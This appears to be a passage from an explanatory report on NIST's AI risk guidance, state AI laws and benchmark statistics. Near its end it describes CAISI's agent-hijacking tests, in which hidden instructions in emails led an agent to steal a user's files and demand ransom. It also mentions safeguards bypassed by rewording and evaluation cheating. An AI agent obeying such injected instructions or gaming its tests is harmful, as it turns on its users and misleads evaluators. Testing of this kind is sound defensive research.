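CAISI acknowledges that little of this rests on settled science. It lists seven difficulties, including that developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities and that realistic tests of some crimes would be dangerous or unethical. It calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" because a model that refused a harmful request would often comply after an attacker reworded it. The draft describes the field as of January 2025 and leaves room for methods to improve.

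### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Like the AI RMF, AI 800-1 lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. The records for a release decision include the basis for judging that the risk is within "the organization's risk tolerances". CAISI also expects developers to revise their safeguards when their risk tolerance changes, and gives an increase in expected benefits as an example of why it might change. Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in principle, but an improvement that makes a model more dangerous often also makes it more valuable to its developer, so a company could raise its tolerance when it most needs a limit.

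AI 800-1 improves on the AI RMF in one respect. It recommends that developers identify threats before training and plan what to do if safeguards fall short. That makes it harder for them to relax their risk limits after a bad test result, at least if outsiders can see the plans. CAISI recommends public transparency reports but accepts that a company may need to restrict sensitive details to national security authorities.

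Commenters disagreed about how demanding the guidance should be. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed the added guidance for other companies in the supply chain and asked CAISI to recommend risk thresholds. In its comments on the first draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) had said that CAISI should label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance yet existed for carrying them out. The second draft includes a milder version of that idea in a footnote, which says that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science.

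With SIIA's label, readers would have known which practices rest on tested methods, but companies would also have had an easy excuse to skip the others. The case for thresholds is stronger for AI 800-1 than for the AI RMF because AI 800-1 covers a short list of severe harms. Experts could plausibly agree, for instance, that a developer should not release a model that lets an untrained person make a weapon capable of killing thousands, though they would still have to agree on how to test whether a model does so.

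### The draft that NIST never finished

NIST released the first draft of its misuse-risk guidelines in July 2024. Its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft in January 2025 and said that more than 70 experts had commented on the first. The comment period for the second draft closed on 15 March 2025.

NIST appears never to have finalized AI 800-1. In early December 2026, the center's news list included the second draft and the later AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final AI 800-1. The omission is strong evidence that NIST set the work aside, though it is not a formal withdrawal.

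The timing probably explains much of this. The second draft came out five days before President Trump took office and cited President Biden's 2023 order on AI as part of its authority. President Trump soon revoked that order. But the draft also cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, and the center's mandate still names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so NIST could finish the document under its current instructions.

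Developers can follow a draft as easily as a final document. But legislatures and government buyers have less reason to adopt a text that NIST might change or abandon, and companies have less reason to base their procedures on it.

### Security guidance

Developers also use NIST's guidance on protecting AI systems from attack. AI 800-1 refers them to NIST's general catalog of security controls and to its Secure Software Development Framework, for which NIST published an AI companion in July 2024. In March 2025, NIST finalized a report that classifies attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025). The classes include poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, where an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*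 (Hamin et al., 2026), concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, with the aim of giving later standards a common vocabulary. NIST also plans more practical documents. *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (Washington Technology, 2026), published in May, describes plans for an AI cybersecurity framework and for "overlays", which are sets of security controls tailored to particular kinds of AI system.

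NIST may also write more guidance for developers on how to respond to AI incidents. More than 400 people attended its May 2026 workshop on the subject, which covered attacks, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including help for model developers and a clearer division of responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

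### NIST's guidance and developers' own frameworks

The leading developers published their own safety frameworks before NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that the company would adopt at each level.

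AI 800-1 recommends matching expected capabilities to safeguards in advance, which is the central idea of all three frameworks. Because the frameworks came first, this match doesn't show that NIST influenced the companies, and NIST may have learned from them. AI 800-1 also advises developers to consider aligning their transparency reports with their earlier promises, including the voluntary commitments to the White House and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

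AI 800-1 recommends a plan for each dangerous capability but does not define the level at which the plan should take effect. In the companies' frameworks, the developer defines that level, chooses the test for it and decides whether the model has reached it. The developer can also rewrite the framework. AI 800-1 does not discourage this, since it accepts any approach the developer considers appropriate and proportionate.

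A reference to NIST in a developer's framework is weak evidence of what the company does, partly because some state laws require large developers to describe how they use recognized standards. This gives companies a reason to mention NIST whether or not its guidance changed their practice. A better check is to compare the lists of records in AI 800-1 with a system card, the report that many developers publish about a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

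When a system card reports that a red team found no serious weakness, a developer following AI 800-1 would also record the team's goal, its expertise, its access to the model and the time it had. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether two employees spent an afternoon on the test or ten specialists spent a month. A developer can meet the objective with a different method, but CAISI suggests that it document that method in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well. A company that cites NIST but provides neither the records nor the explanation is not following the guidance.

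### Measuring use by other companies

Adoption of NIST's guidance is hard to measure because the guidance is free, so there are no sales figures, and a company can use part of it without telling anyone. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) suggests that researchers could track the adoption of AI standards using signals such as downloads, citations, surveys of potential adopters and comparisons of companies' published material with a standard's recommendations. Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote the study under an agreement with NIST, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

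Downloads, citations and surveys can each mislead as evidence that developers use NIST's guidance. Students and journalists also download the AI RMF, and a company can cite it without following it. Survey answers depend heavily on the question. A manager who once borrowed the AI RMF's definition of risk could honestly say that the company "uses" it, and so could one whose staff work through the subcategories for every system. The result also depends on who replies, because companies with a well-organized AI program are probably more willing to answer questions about it. A survey percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample and the exact wording of the question.

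A more useful survey would ask about particular actions, such as whether the company recorded its risk tolerance before testing its most recent system and whether a test result had ever led it to delay a release. Comparing published material, as Lane suggests, avoids relying on a manager's memory, though it works only for companies that publish their procedures.

### Does using the guidance reduce harm?

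A company might adopt NIST's guidance in full and have no fewer failures. Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and described the research on emerging technologies such as AI as "even more scarce or nonexistent". One reason is that people who develop standards often treat publication as the goal. Lane's study proposes a way to collect evidence on outcomes but doesn't report any.

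Lane writes about consensus standards from bodies such as ISO, but the approach would also work for NIST's guidance. Researchers first set out how a standard is supposed to have an effect: experts contribute time and knowledge, a committee writes a document, companies adopt it, and their systems become more trustworthy or cheaper to build. Researchers then collect data at each step. If nothing improves, they can see whether companies ignored the standard or adopted it without benefit. These two problems call for different remedies.

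Working out what would have happened without the standard is harder. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, researchers follow two groups of companies for a year and count serious failures per 100 AI systems.

| | Before the standard | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted it | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Companies that did not | 14 | 12 | −2 |

Looking only at the adopters, the standard seems to have prevented four failures per 100 systems. But failures also fell by two among companies that did not adopt it, perhaps because everyone's models improved. Comparing the two groups at the end of the year gives a difference of six, which is even more misleading, because the adopters had fewer failures to begin with. Lane recommends comparing the changes, a method called difference-in-differences:

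(6 − 10) − (12 − 14) = −2

This estimate implies that the standard prevented two failures per 100 systems. The method removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard. That may not hold, because developers choose whether to adopt it. If the adopters also hired safety engineers that year, the estimate would include any failures the engineers prevented.

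Lane discusses other obstacles. A company may follow several standards at once, so researchers have to separate their effects. "Error" means something different in hiring software than in farm machinery, and a standard that works in one industry may fail in another. The benefits may also take a long time to appear. In agricultural research, investments most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, although Lane thinks AI's pace could shorten the wait. Randomized trials are expensive, but studies that use existing data can be much cheaper.

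The approach is well established in fields such as development economics, but nobody has yet tried it on standards. Lane also recommends independent evaluators. The study itself gives a reason for using them, since it states that consensus standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust", which is one of the claims an evaluation would have to test.

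Frontier models are especially hard to study this way. Only a few companies make them, so there is no large group of similar companies to compare. The worst harms are also rare. If the chance of a catastrophic misuse were 1% a year and good guidance cut it to 0.5%, the chance of avoiding one for a decade would be about 90% without the guidance and 95% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the guidance worked, even though it had halved the risk.

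Researchers would have to use more frequent events instead, such as successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, or smaller cases of misuse. Developers hold most of that information. AI 800-1 already recommends that they compare past risk assessments with the actual effects of similar models, where they can get the data, and share verified misuse reports with incident databases and other developers. If several companies did both in a common format, researchers could at least check whether the assessments predict misuse. Without waiting for a catastrophe, a company that expected its safeguards to stop nearly all attempts at misuse, but found hundreds of successes, would have reason to doubt its assessment methods.

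## State laws and government buyers that rely on the framework

A NIST document can gain legal effect without any change to its text if someone with legal power refers to it. A legislature can give companies that follow it a legal defense, or require companies to disclose which standards they use. A buyer can write it into a contract. In an ordinary lawsuit, either side can point to it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

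Colorado and Texas chose the legal defense, while California and New York chose disclosure. Colorado has since dropped its defense, so only Texas's is in force.

| Law | Reference to NIST or to standards | Who has to comply | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Defense for companies that cured a violation and complied with the AI RMF or an equivalent | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | $20,000 per violation | Never enforced; replacement due on 1 January 2027 |
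| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | Developers and users of automated tools for decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | $20,000 per violation | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 149) | Defense that mentions the Generative AI Profile | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas or does business there | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day for a continuing one | In force since 1 January 2026 |
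| California SB 53 | Duty to publish how the company uses national and international standards | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duty | Frontier developers above a similar revenue threshold | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Colorado's defense and its repeal

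Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company accused of a violation had a defense if it had discovered and cured the problem and otherwise complied with a recognized framework. The act named the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It also accepted other frameworks at least as demanding, and any that the state's attorney general designated. The company had to prove that it qualified for the defense, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance.

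Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The state had moved the start date from February to June 2026, and in April the AI developer xAI challenged the act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not mention NIST, and complying with it "is not a defense" to claims under other laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the bill also drops the earlier act's duty to carry out impact assessments. Instead, a company must tell people when an automated tool will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role and must offer a human review on request,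 as far as that is commercially reasonable.

These duties are easier to apply without an outside framework. A company can check whether it sent an explanation within 30 days, but "reasonable care" is much vaguer, and the reference to the AI RMF helped define it.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. At the October hearing on the draft, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 more months to comply (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

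### What the Texas clause requires

A Texas law bans a few uses of AI, including systems designed to encourage suicide or crime and systems deployed to discriminate unlawfully. Most of the bans cover only intentional conduct. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) notes that the law also widens the state's power to investigate companies.

Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a court may not find a company liable if the company discovers the violation in one of four ways:

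- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including by a red team
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the company also "substantially complies" with the Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework

Following NIST's guidance is therefore not a defense by itself, and it matters only for a violation that the company finds through internal review. The act names the profile but not the AI RMF, which would probably count as another recognized framework.

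The clause refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so Texas does not have to amend its law whenever NIST updates the document. The wording also allows NIST, or a White House instructing it, to change what a Texas company needs to do to qualify.

### A recruiting firm accused of discrimination

Suppose a Dallas recruiting firm with 30 employees uses a language model to rank job applicants. In September 2026, a manager instructs the model to rank applicants over 50 lower. In October, staff find the instruction during a quarterly internal review and delete it. In November, a rejected applicant files a complaint on the attorney general's website.

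The attorney general can demand a description of the system, its data, its known limitations and any metrics the firm uses to evaluate it. If the attorney general concludes that the firm broke the law, the firm gets written notice and 60 days to fix the violation. The state cannot sue if the firm fixes it in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

Deleting the instruction may not count as a cure, because other people now have the jobs. If a court considers the violation impossible to cure, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000. If the court instead treated the instruction as a violation that continued for 30 days, the daily penalties would total between $60,000 and $1.2 million.

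In court, the state would have to show that the firm intended to discriminate. Lower rankings for older applicants would not be enough by themselves, but the manager's written instruction would be strong evidence. The firm might argue that the manager acted alone.

To use the NIST defense, the firm would need to show that it found the instruction through an internal review process and that it substantially complied with the profile. Dated minutes of the October review would help establish the first. The act does not specify who must prove the defense, but defendants usually must, so the firm should prepare to do so.

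The wording leaves several questions for a court:

- How much compliance is "substantial"? A firm that carried out 60 of the profile's 200 or more suggested actions could argue that those were the relevant ones.
- When did the firm have to comply? It might have started following the profile only after the manager wrote the instruction, or after the complaint arrived.
- Does the firm have to fix the problem? The clause requires only that it discover the violation. Colorado's old defense required a cure as well.

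The firm could avoid these arguments about NIST if it had found the problem by testing, because testing counts whether or not the firm follows any framework. For example, staff might have submitted pairs of résumés that were identical except for age.

Even the applicant's complaint might count as feedback from a person who believes a violation has occurred. Under that literal reading, almost any company that learns of its own violation has a defense. A court might well reject that reading, since it would let the state penalize very few companies that had not cured their violations.

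Whatever the court decided, the defense would apply only to the state's case. The applicant could not sue under the act but could still sue under federal age discrimination law, where the Texas clause would not protect the firm.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The law does not name NIST or require developers to adopt any particular standard. A developer could satisfy this clause with a fairly thin description.

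The developer also has to follow the framework it publishes. If a company states there that it gives its red teams the time and access recommended in AI 800-1, but gives them only one afternoon, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A voluntary NIST practice becomes enforceable against a company that promises to follow it. The company can withdraw the promise, but it has to publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

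SB 53 is also more specific than NIST about extreme harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under the law, each developer still chooses the capability thresholds at which it will act.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also changed the test for a large developer from computing costs to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

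A new office in New York's financial regulator will administer the act. The office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This is a second way for federal guidance to gain a role in New York law, but only if the office approves a particular document.

Neither state's law makes clear whether an unfinished NIST draft such as AI 800-1 counts as a national standard, so a developer has a plausible excuse for not discussing the draft.

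### Evidence of reasonable care

NIST's guidance can also matter in a negligence suit, even if no statute mentions it. The injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts often consider whether the company followed industry standards when they decide this, but that alone does not guarantee either outcome.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about on working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same logic, an AI developer could meet every common standard and still be held liable if it skipped an obvious safeguard.

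The recruiting firm could cite its quarterly reviews as evidence of care. But the applicant's lawyer could ask why the firm let one manager change the model's instructions without approval, when the AI RMF recommends defining who oversees an AI system. The firm's records might also show that it had noticed this weakness months earlier. Because good documentation can help an injured person win, a cynical company has a reason to keep fewer records.

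### Federal attempts to override state law

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can do so by statute, and a court can if it finds the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. As of June 2026 neither Congress nor a court had overridden the state AI laws, according to GLACIS (2026), an AI compliance vendor. The court order in Colorado was temporary.

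Federal pressure has still had an effect. According to Goodwin, concern about overregulation, seen partly in the administration's efforts, led Colorado to set up the committee that recommended the new law. When Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed the Legislature's act in June 2025, he attached a statement telling state agencies to do what is necessary to protect the state's federal funding if federal law bars states from enforcing AI rules.

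A federal override of state AI laws could also weaken NIST's influence. If Congress stopped Texas from enforcing its bans, companies would no longer need the defense. If it overrode the disclosure laws, frontier developers would lose a legal reason to explain how they use NIST's guidance. Unless Congress replaced these state provisions with a federal one, the guidance would have legal effect mainly through contracts and ordinary lawsuits.

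### Federal buyers

Governments can refuse to buy from suppliers they cannot regulate. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. The agreement supports USAi, a platform where government employees can try AI models before their agencies decide what to buy.

CAISI will help GSA test how well models perform, how secure they are and whether they suit agencies' work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The news site MeriTalk reports that this includes choosing benchmarks and interpreting the results. The two agencies also plan guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments", meaning tests before an agency starts using a system, even though the public may already have been using the same model for months.

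The announcement does not set a passing score, bar any model from purchase or require suppliers to follow the AI RMF. The tests may influence what agencies buy, but the agreement places no new duty on suppliers.

An agency buying a system to sort benefit claims could require, as a condition of purchase, that the supplier document its risk tolerance before testing and hand over the test results before delivery. A supplier that refused would lose the contract, and the agency could withhold payment from one that agreed but didn't do the work. Unlike the Texas defense, this condition would let the agency inspect the evidence before anyone gets hurt.

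Governments can also use their purchasing power for goals other than safety. FedScoop notes that the Trump administration has tried to tighten its control over AI outputs that conflict with its policies, so a supplier could face conditions that have little to do with whether its system works.

### Bank examiners

Banking offers the clearest example of a federal body adapting NIST's framework for one industry. In February 2026, the Treasury Department released a financial services version of the AI RMF and a lexicon of AI terms, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026). The trade magazine Independent Banker reports that the lexicon is meant to get banks and their examiners using the same terms.

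The OCC's framework for bank examiners, which followed on 4 November, appears to have a different origin. Its executive summary and opening notes refer to the OCC's own guidance on managing model risk and to the September executive order on "super intelligence", but do not mention NIST. The OCC groups the framework's 16 components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance rather than NIST's four functions.

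Much of the advice still resembles the AI RMF. Banks may keep an inventory of AI systems, name the people responsible for them and test them before use. But these practices are common in risk management, so the overlap is weak evidence that the OCC borrowed from NIST.

The AI RMF calls on an organization to determine and document its risk tolerance for an AI system, while the OCC does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI. It wants them to handle AI within the limits they already have for credit, compliance and other risks. That is sensible for a bank, which has such limits and a supervisor to question them, but the recruiting firm in Dallas probably has neither.

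The OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it indicates what examiners may consider. Banks will probably read it closely to prepare for examiners' questions.

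### Paperwork or a usable rule?

Supporters can argue that clauses like the one in Texas help small firms. A company with 30 employees cannot easily pay lawyers to work out what a vague duty means for its software. NIST's guidance is free, public and the same in every state, so the firm can keep one set of records wherever it does business. The Chamber of Commerce made a related argument in Colorado, where it asked for practical guidance and rules that fit existing compliance programs.

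Critics can respond that a legal defense for following a framework rewards companies for producing documents, whether or not their systems work. A large company can assign a department to the profile's suggested actions, while the recruiting firm might have one employee working on them part-time. If judges came to expect extensive documentation, the defense would favor large companies, which need the help least.

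The paperwork criticism is only partly right about Texas. To use the defense there, a company must have discovered the violation as well as having the paperwork. This rewards companies for looking for problems, but not for fixing them.

The claim about small firms is weaker than it first appears. Crenshaw complained that a promise by Colorado's attorney general to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gave businesses nothing concrete to plan around. "Substantially complies" has the same problem because the NIST framework is a long list of suggestions. In Texas, the recruiting firm would get more practical protection from the 60-day cure period and the testing defense, neither of which depends on NIST.

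A legislature could make the defense more useful by naming a few practices that a small firm can afford and an outsider can check. For the recruiting firm, these might be testing the model on matched résumés before launch, keeping a log of changes to its instructions, and correcting any violation within a fixed time. The firm would then know what it had to do, and the attorney general could ask for the test results and the log.

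## Guidance on benchmark tests and their statistics

An attorney general or government buyer who asks for test results also has to judge how much to trust them. NIST published two relevant documents in early 2026. NIST AI 800-2 is CAISI's draft guide to planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests, and NIST AI 800-3 is a report on the statistics of the scores. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a passing score.

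### Planning, running and reporting a test

CAISI released the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the main audience is technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators, though buyers who read test reports should benefit too. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but considers them especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money. The draft has a glossary and three parts, on setting the aim and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results.

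Suppose a state agency wants a model to answer its staff's questions about who qualifies for housing assistance. The agency first has to decide what to measure, such as how often the model is right in ordinary use or how well it can do with the best tools and prompts. A buyer usually needs the first measurement, while AI 800-1 calls for the second in tests of dangerous capabilities.

The agency then needs a benchmark that resembles its work. A high score on a well-known law exam might be weak evidence that the model knows local housing rules. Automated benchmarks are unsuitable for some aims. For example, to find out whether staff make fewer mistakes with the model than without it, the agency would need an uplift study, which tests people.

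Running a benchmark involves many small decisions: how to word the instructions, which tools to provide, how many attempts to allow and how to mark the answers. Two testers can get different scores on the same benchmark because they made these decisions differently. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, with internet access, unaware that other evaluators ran it offline. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the benchmark's documentation stated no clear preference, so CAISI noticed the difference only when it read the other evaluators' published transcripts (the step-by-step logs of a test).

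When reporting results, the agency would give the score, its uncertainty, the model version and the settings. CAISI also encourages evaluators to share transcripts so that outsiders can look for faults. Evaluators who must keep transcripts secret can still describe how they set up the test and checked the logs.

The comment period closed on 31 March. NIST's questions included which of the practices are already established and which are only emerging. CAISI does not plan to publish the comments, but some commenters have published their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into the reliability of agents, covering 14 models and more than 500 runs. Reliability matters because an average score can hide the fact that an agent succeeds at a task one day and fails at it the next.

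The January text appears to be the latest version. In guidance from July, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of testing bodies that includes CAISI, still cited the initial draft for advice on testing agents. The draft of AI 200-2 that NIST released in August is a separate framework for designing evaluations.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Suppose an agency tests a model on 200 benchmark questions and it answers 140 correctly, a score of 70%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes two things this score could describe: benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on those 200 questions, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The agency cares about generalized accuracy because its staff will ask the model new questions.

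The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the true value. For a simple average, it is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, n. If every answer is either right or wrong and p is the proportion that are right, the formula becomes:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

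The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the agency would report a range from about 64% to 76%. To halve the standard error, it would need four times as many questions.

This formula assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample from the wider population, so it describes uncertainty about generalized accuracy. It overstates uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, because when the questions are fixed, only the model's answers to them can vary from run to run. Averaging repeated runs reduces that variation.

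For example, the agency might run the benchmark many times and find that the model always gets 120 questions right, always gets 40 wrong and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its average is still 70%. The uncertainty now has two components:

- W, the variance within questions, comes from the model's inconsistency. It is the average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly. Only the 40 inconsistent questions contribute, and W is 0.05.
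- B, the variance between questions, shows how much pᵢ differs from one question to another. Here it is 0.16.

With n questions and K runs of each, the formulas are:

standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / (n × K))

standard error of generalized accuracy = √((B + W / K) / n)

| Standard error, in percentage points | 1 run | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
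| Generalized accuracy | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Ten runs make the agency much more certain of the model's accuracy, but almost only on these 200 questions. If the agency needs a model that is right at least 66% of the time, ten runs would show that the model meets the requirement on the benchmark, but not that it will do so for the staff, because the 95% interval for generalized accuracy still starts at about 64%.

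A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 200 questions as 2,000 separate questions. That gives a standard error of 1.0 point, which is twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy and about a third of the correct figure for generalized accuracy.

The distinction also affects comparisons. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When both models answer the same questions, a tester can learn more from the questions on which they disagree than from their scores alone. Suppose the first model scores 70% on a single run and a second scores 75%, a lead of ten questions. If the second model alone was right on 12 questions and the first alone was right on two, the standard error of the lead is 1.8 points, and the lead is probably real. If those numbers were 30 and 20, the scores would be the same, but the standard error would be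 3.5 points, and luck could easily explain the lead.

The weak point of this method is its assumption that the questions are a random sample. Benchmark developers tend to pick questions that are easy to mark, or that were hard for the models of the day. If the agency took its 200 questions from a training manual and the staff mostly ask about cases the manual leaves out, accuracy in use could fall far outside the range from 64% to 76%, and the formula would not show it. The same problem affects safety tests that use hacking puzzles to represent attacks on real networks. To address this, NIST recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they are measuring and what they are assuming, so that readers can at least object if the questions do not represent the work.

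### Modeling the difficulty of questions

An average gives the same credit for an easy question as for a hard one. NIST demonstrates an alternative called a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d

Here p is the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly, a is the model's ability, and d is how easy the question is. The left side, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1. The method is "mixed" because each model has a fixed ability, while d is a random draw from a bell curve centered on zero, which represents the wider population of questions. The evaluator estimates the abilities and the width of the curve from the test results.

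The table below uses invented abilities of 1.2 and 0.7.

| Question | Chance that model A is right (a = 1.2) | Chance that model B is right (a = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = 1.5) | 94% | 90% |
| Average (d = 0) | 77% | 67% |
| Hard (d = −1.5) | 43% | 31% |

The difference in ability is the same throughout, but A's lead grows from four points on the easy question to 12 on the hard one. The evaluator averages p over the bell curve to get generalized accuracy. If the curve's standard deviation is 1.5, model A's generalized accuracy is about 70%. This is below its 77% on an average question because hard questions lower its average more than easy ones raise it.

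NIST applied generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, and the confidence intervals were narrower. NIST also used the GLMMs to examine differences in question difficulty, which an average hides. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was especially hard for the 22 AI models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. Either people and AI models struggle with different questions, or the labels are wrong.

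A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. The models were more likely to give different answers to the same question on the arguments, while their performance varied more between questions on the tables. A developer could look for the kinds of table that cause trouble, while for the arguments it might help to ask each question several times and take the most common answer.

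Other researchers have also used the technique. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied it to safety benchmarks, with a random effect for each prompt to account for repeated runs. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used separate terms for the AI model, the question and the document when comparing models' yes/no answers to questions on 200 research papers.

The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The simple version above assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve and that a single number captures an AI model's ability. The second assumption is doubtful for a model that reads tables well but reasons badly. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but that takes statistical skill. The housing agency could reasonably keep the simple average, which NIST considers valid for generalized accuracy, as long as it reports the right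 standard error.

### One attempt or twenty-five

A score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. In CAISI's January 2025 study of agent hijacking, hidden instructions for five different tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so neither figure is a guide to current models. The gap between them is still instructive, because an attacker who can send one email can usually send 25. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

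1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, and one that works 10% of the time has a 93% chance. A tester who tried each attack once might reasonably call the first one negligible, but would be wrong about any system that attackers can try repeatedly.

At 57%, the formula gives near certainty after 25 attempts, but CAISI measured 80%, probably because 57% was an average over very different cases. Some attacks worked nearly every time, while others almost never worked and repeating them helped little. CAISI therefore also recommends looking at each task separately. One of the five tasks was sending a harmless email and another was stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom, so an average that counts them equally is a poor measure of danger.

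For useful work, repetition instead lowers the chance that every attempt succeeds. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has only a 7% chance of completing it 25 times in a row, if the attempts are independent.

The study also showed how quickly a security benchmark can go out of date. In one set of tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), on new attacks for the model being tested, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks may only mean that the model's developer has seen them before. In a later post, NIST said the risk was growing because companies increasingly use agents to process email, websites and code from outside sources.

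### Models that cheat

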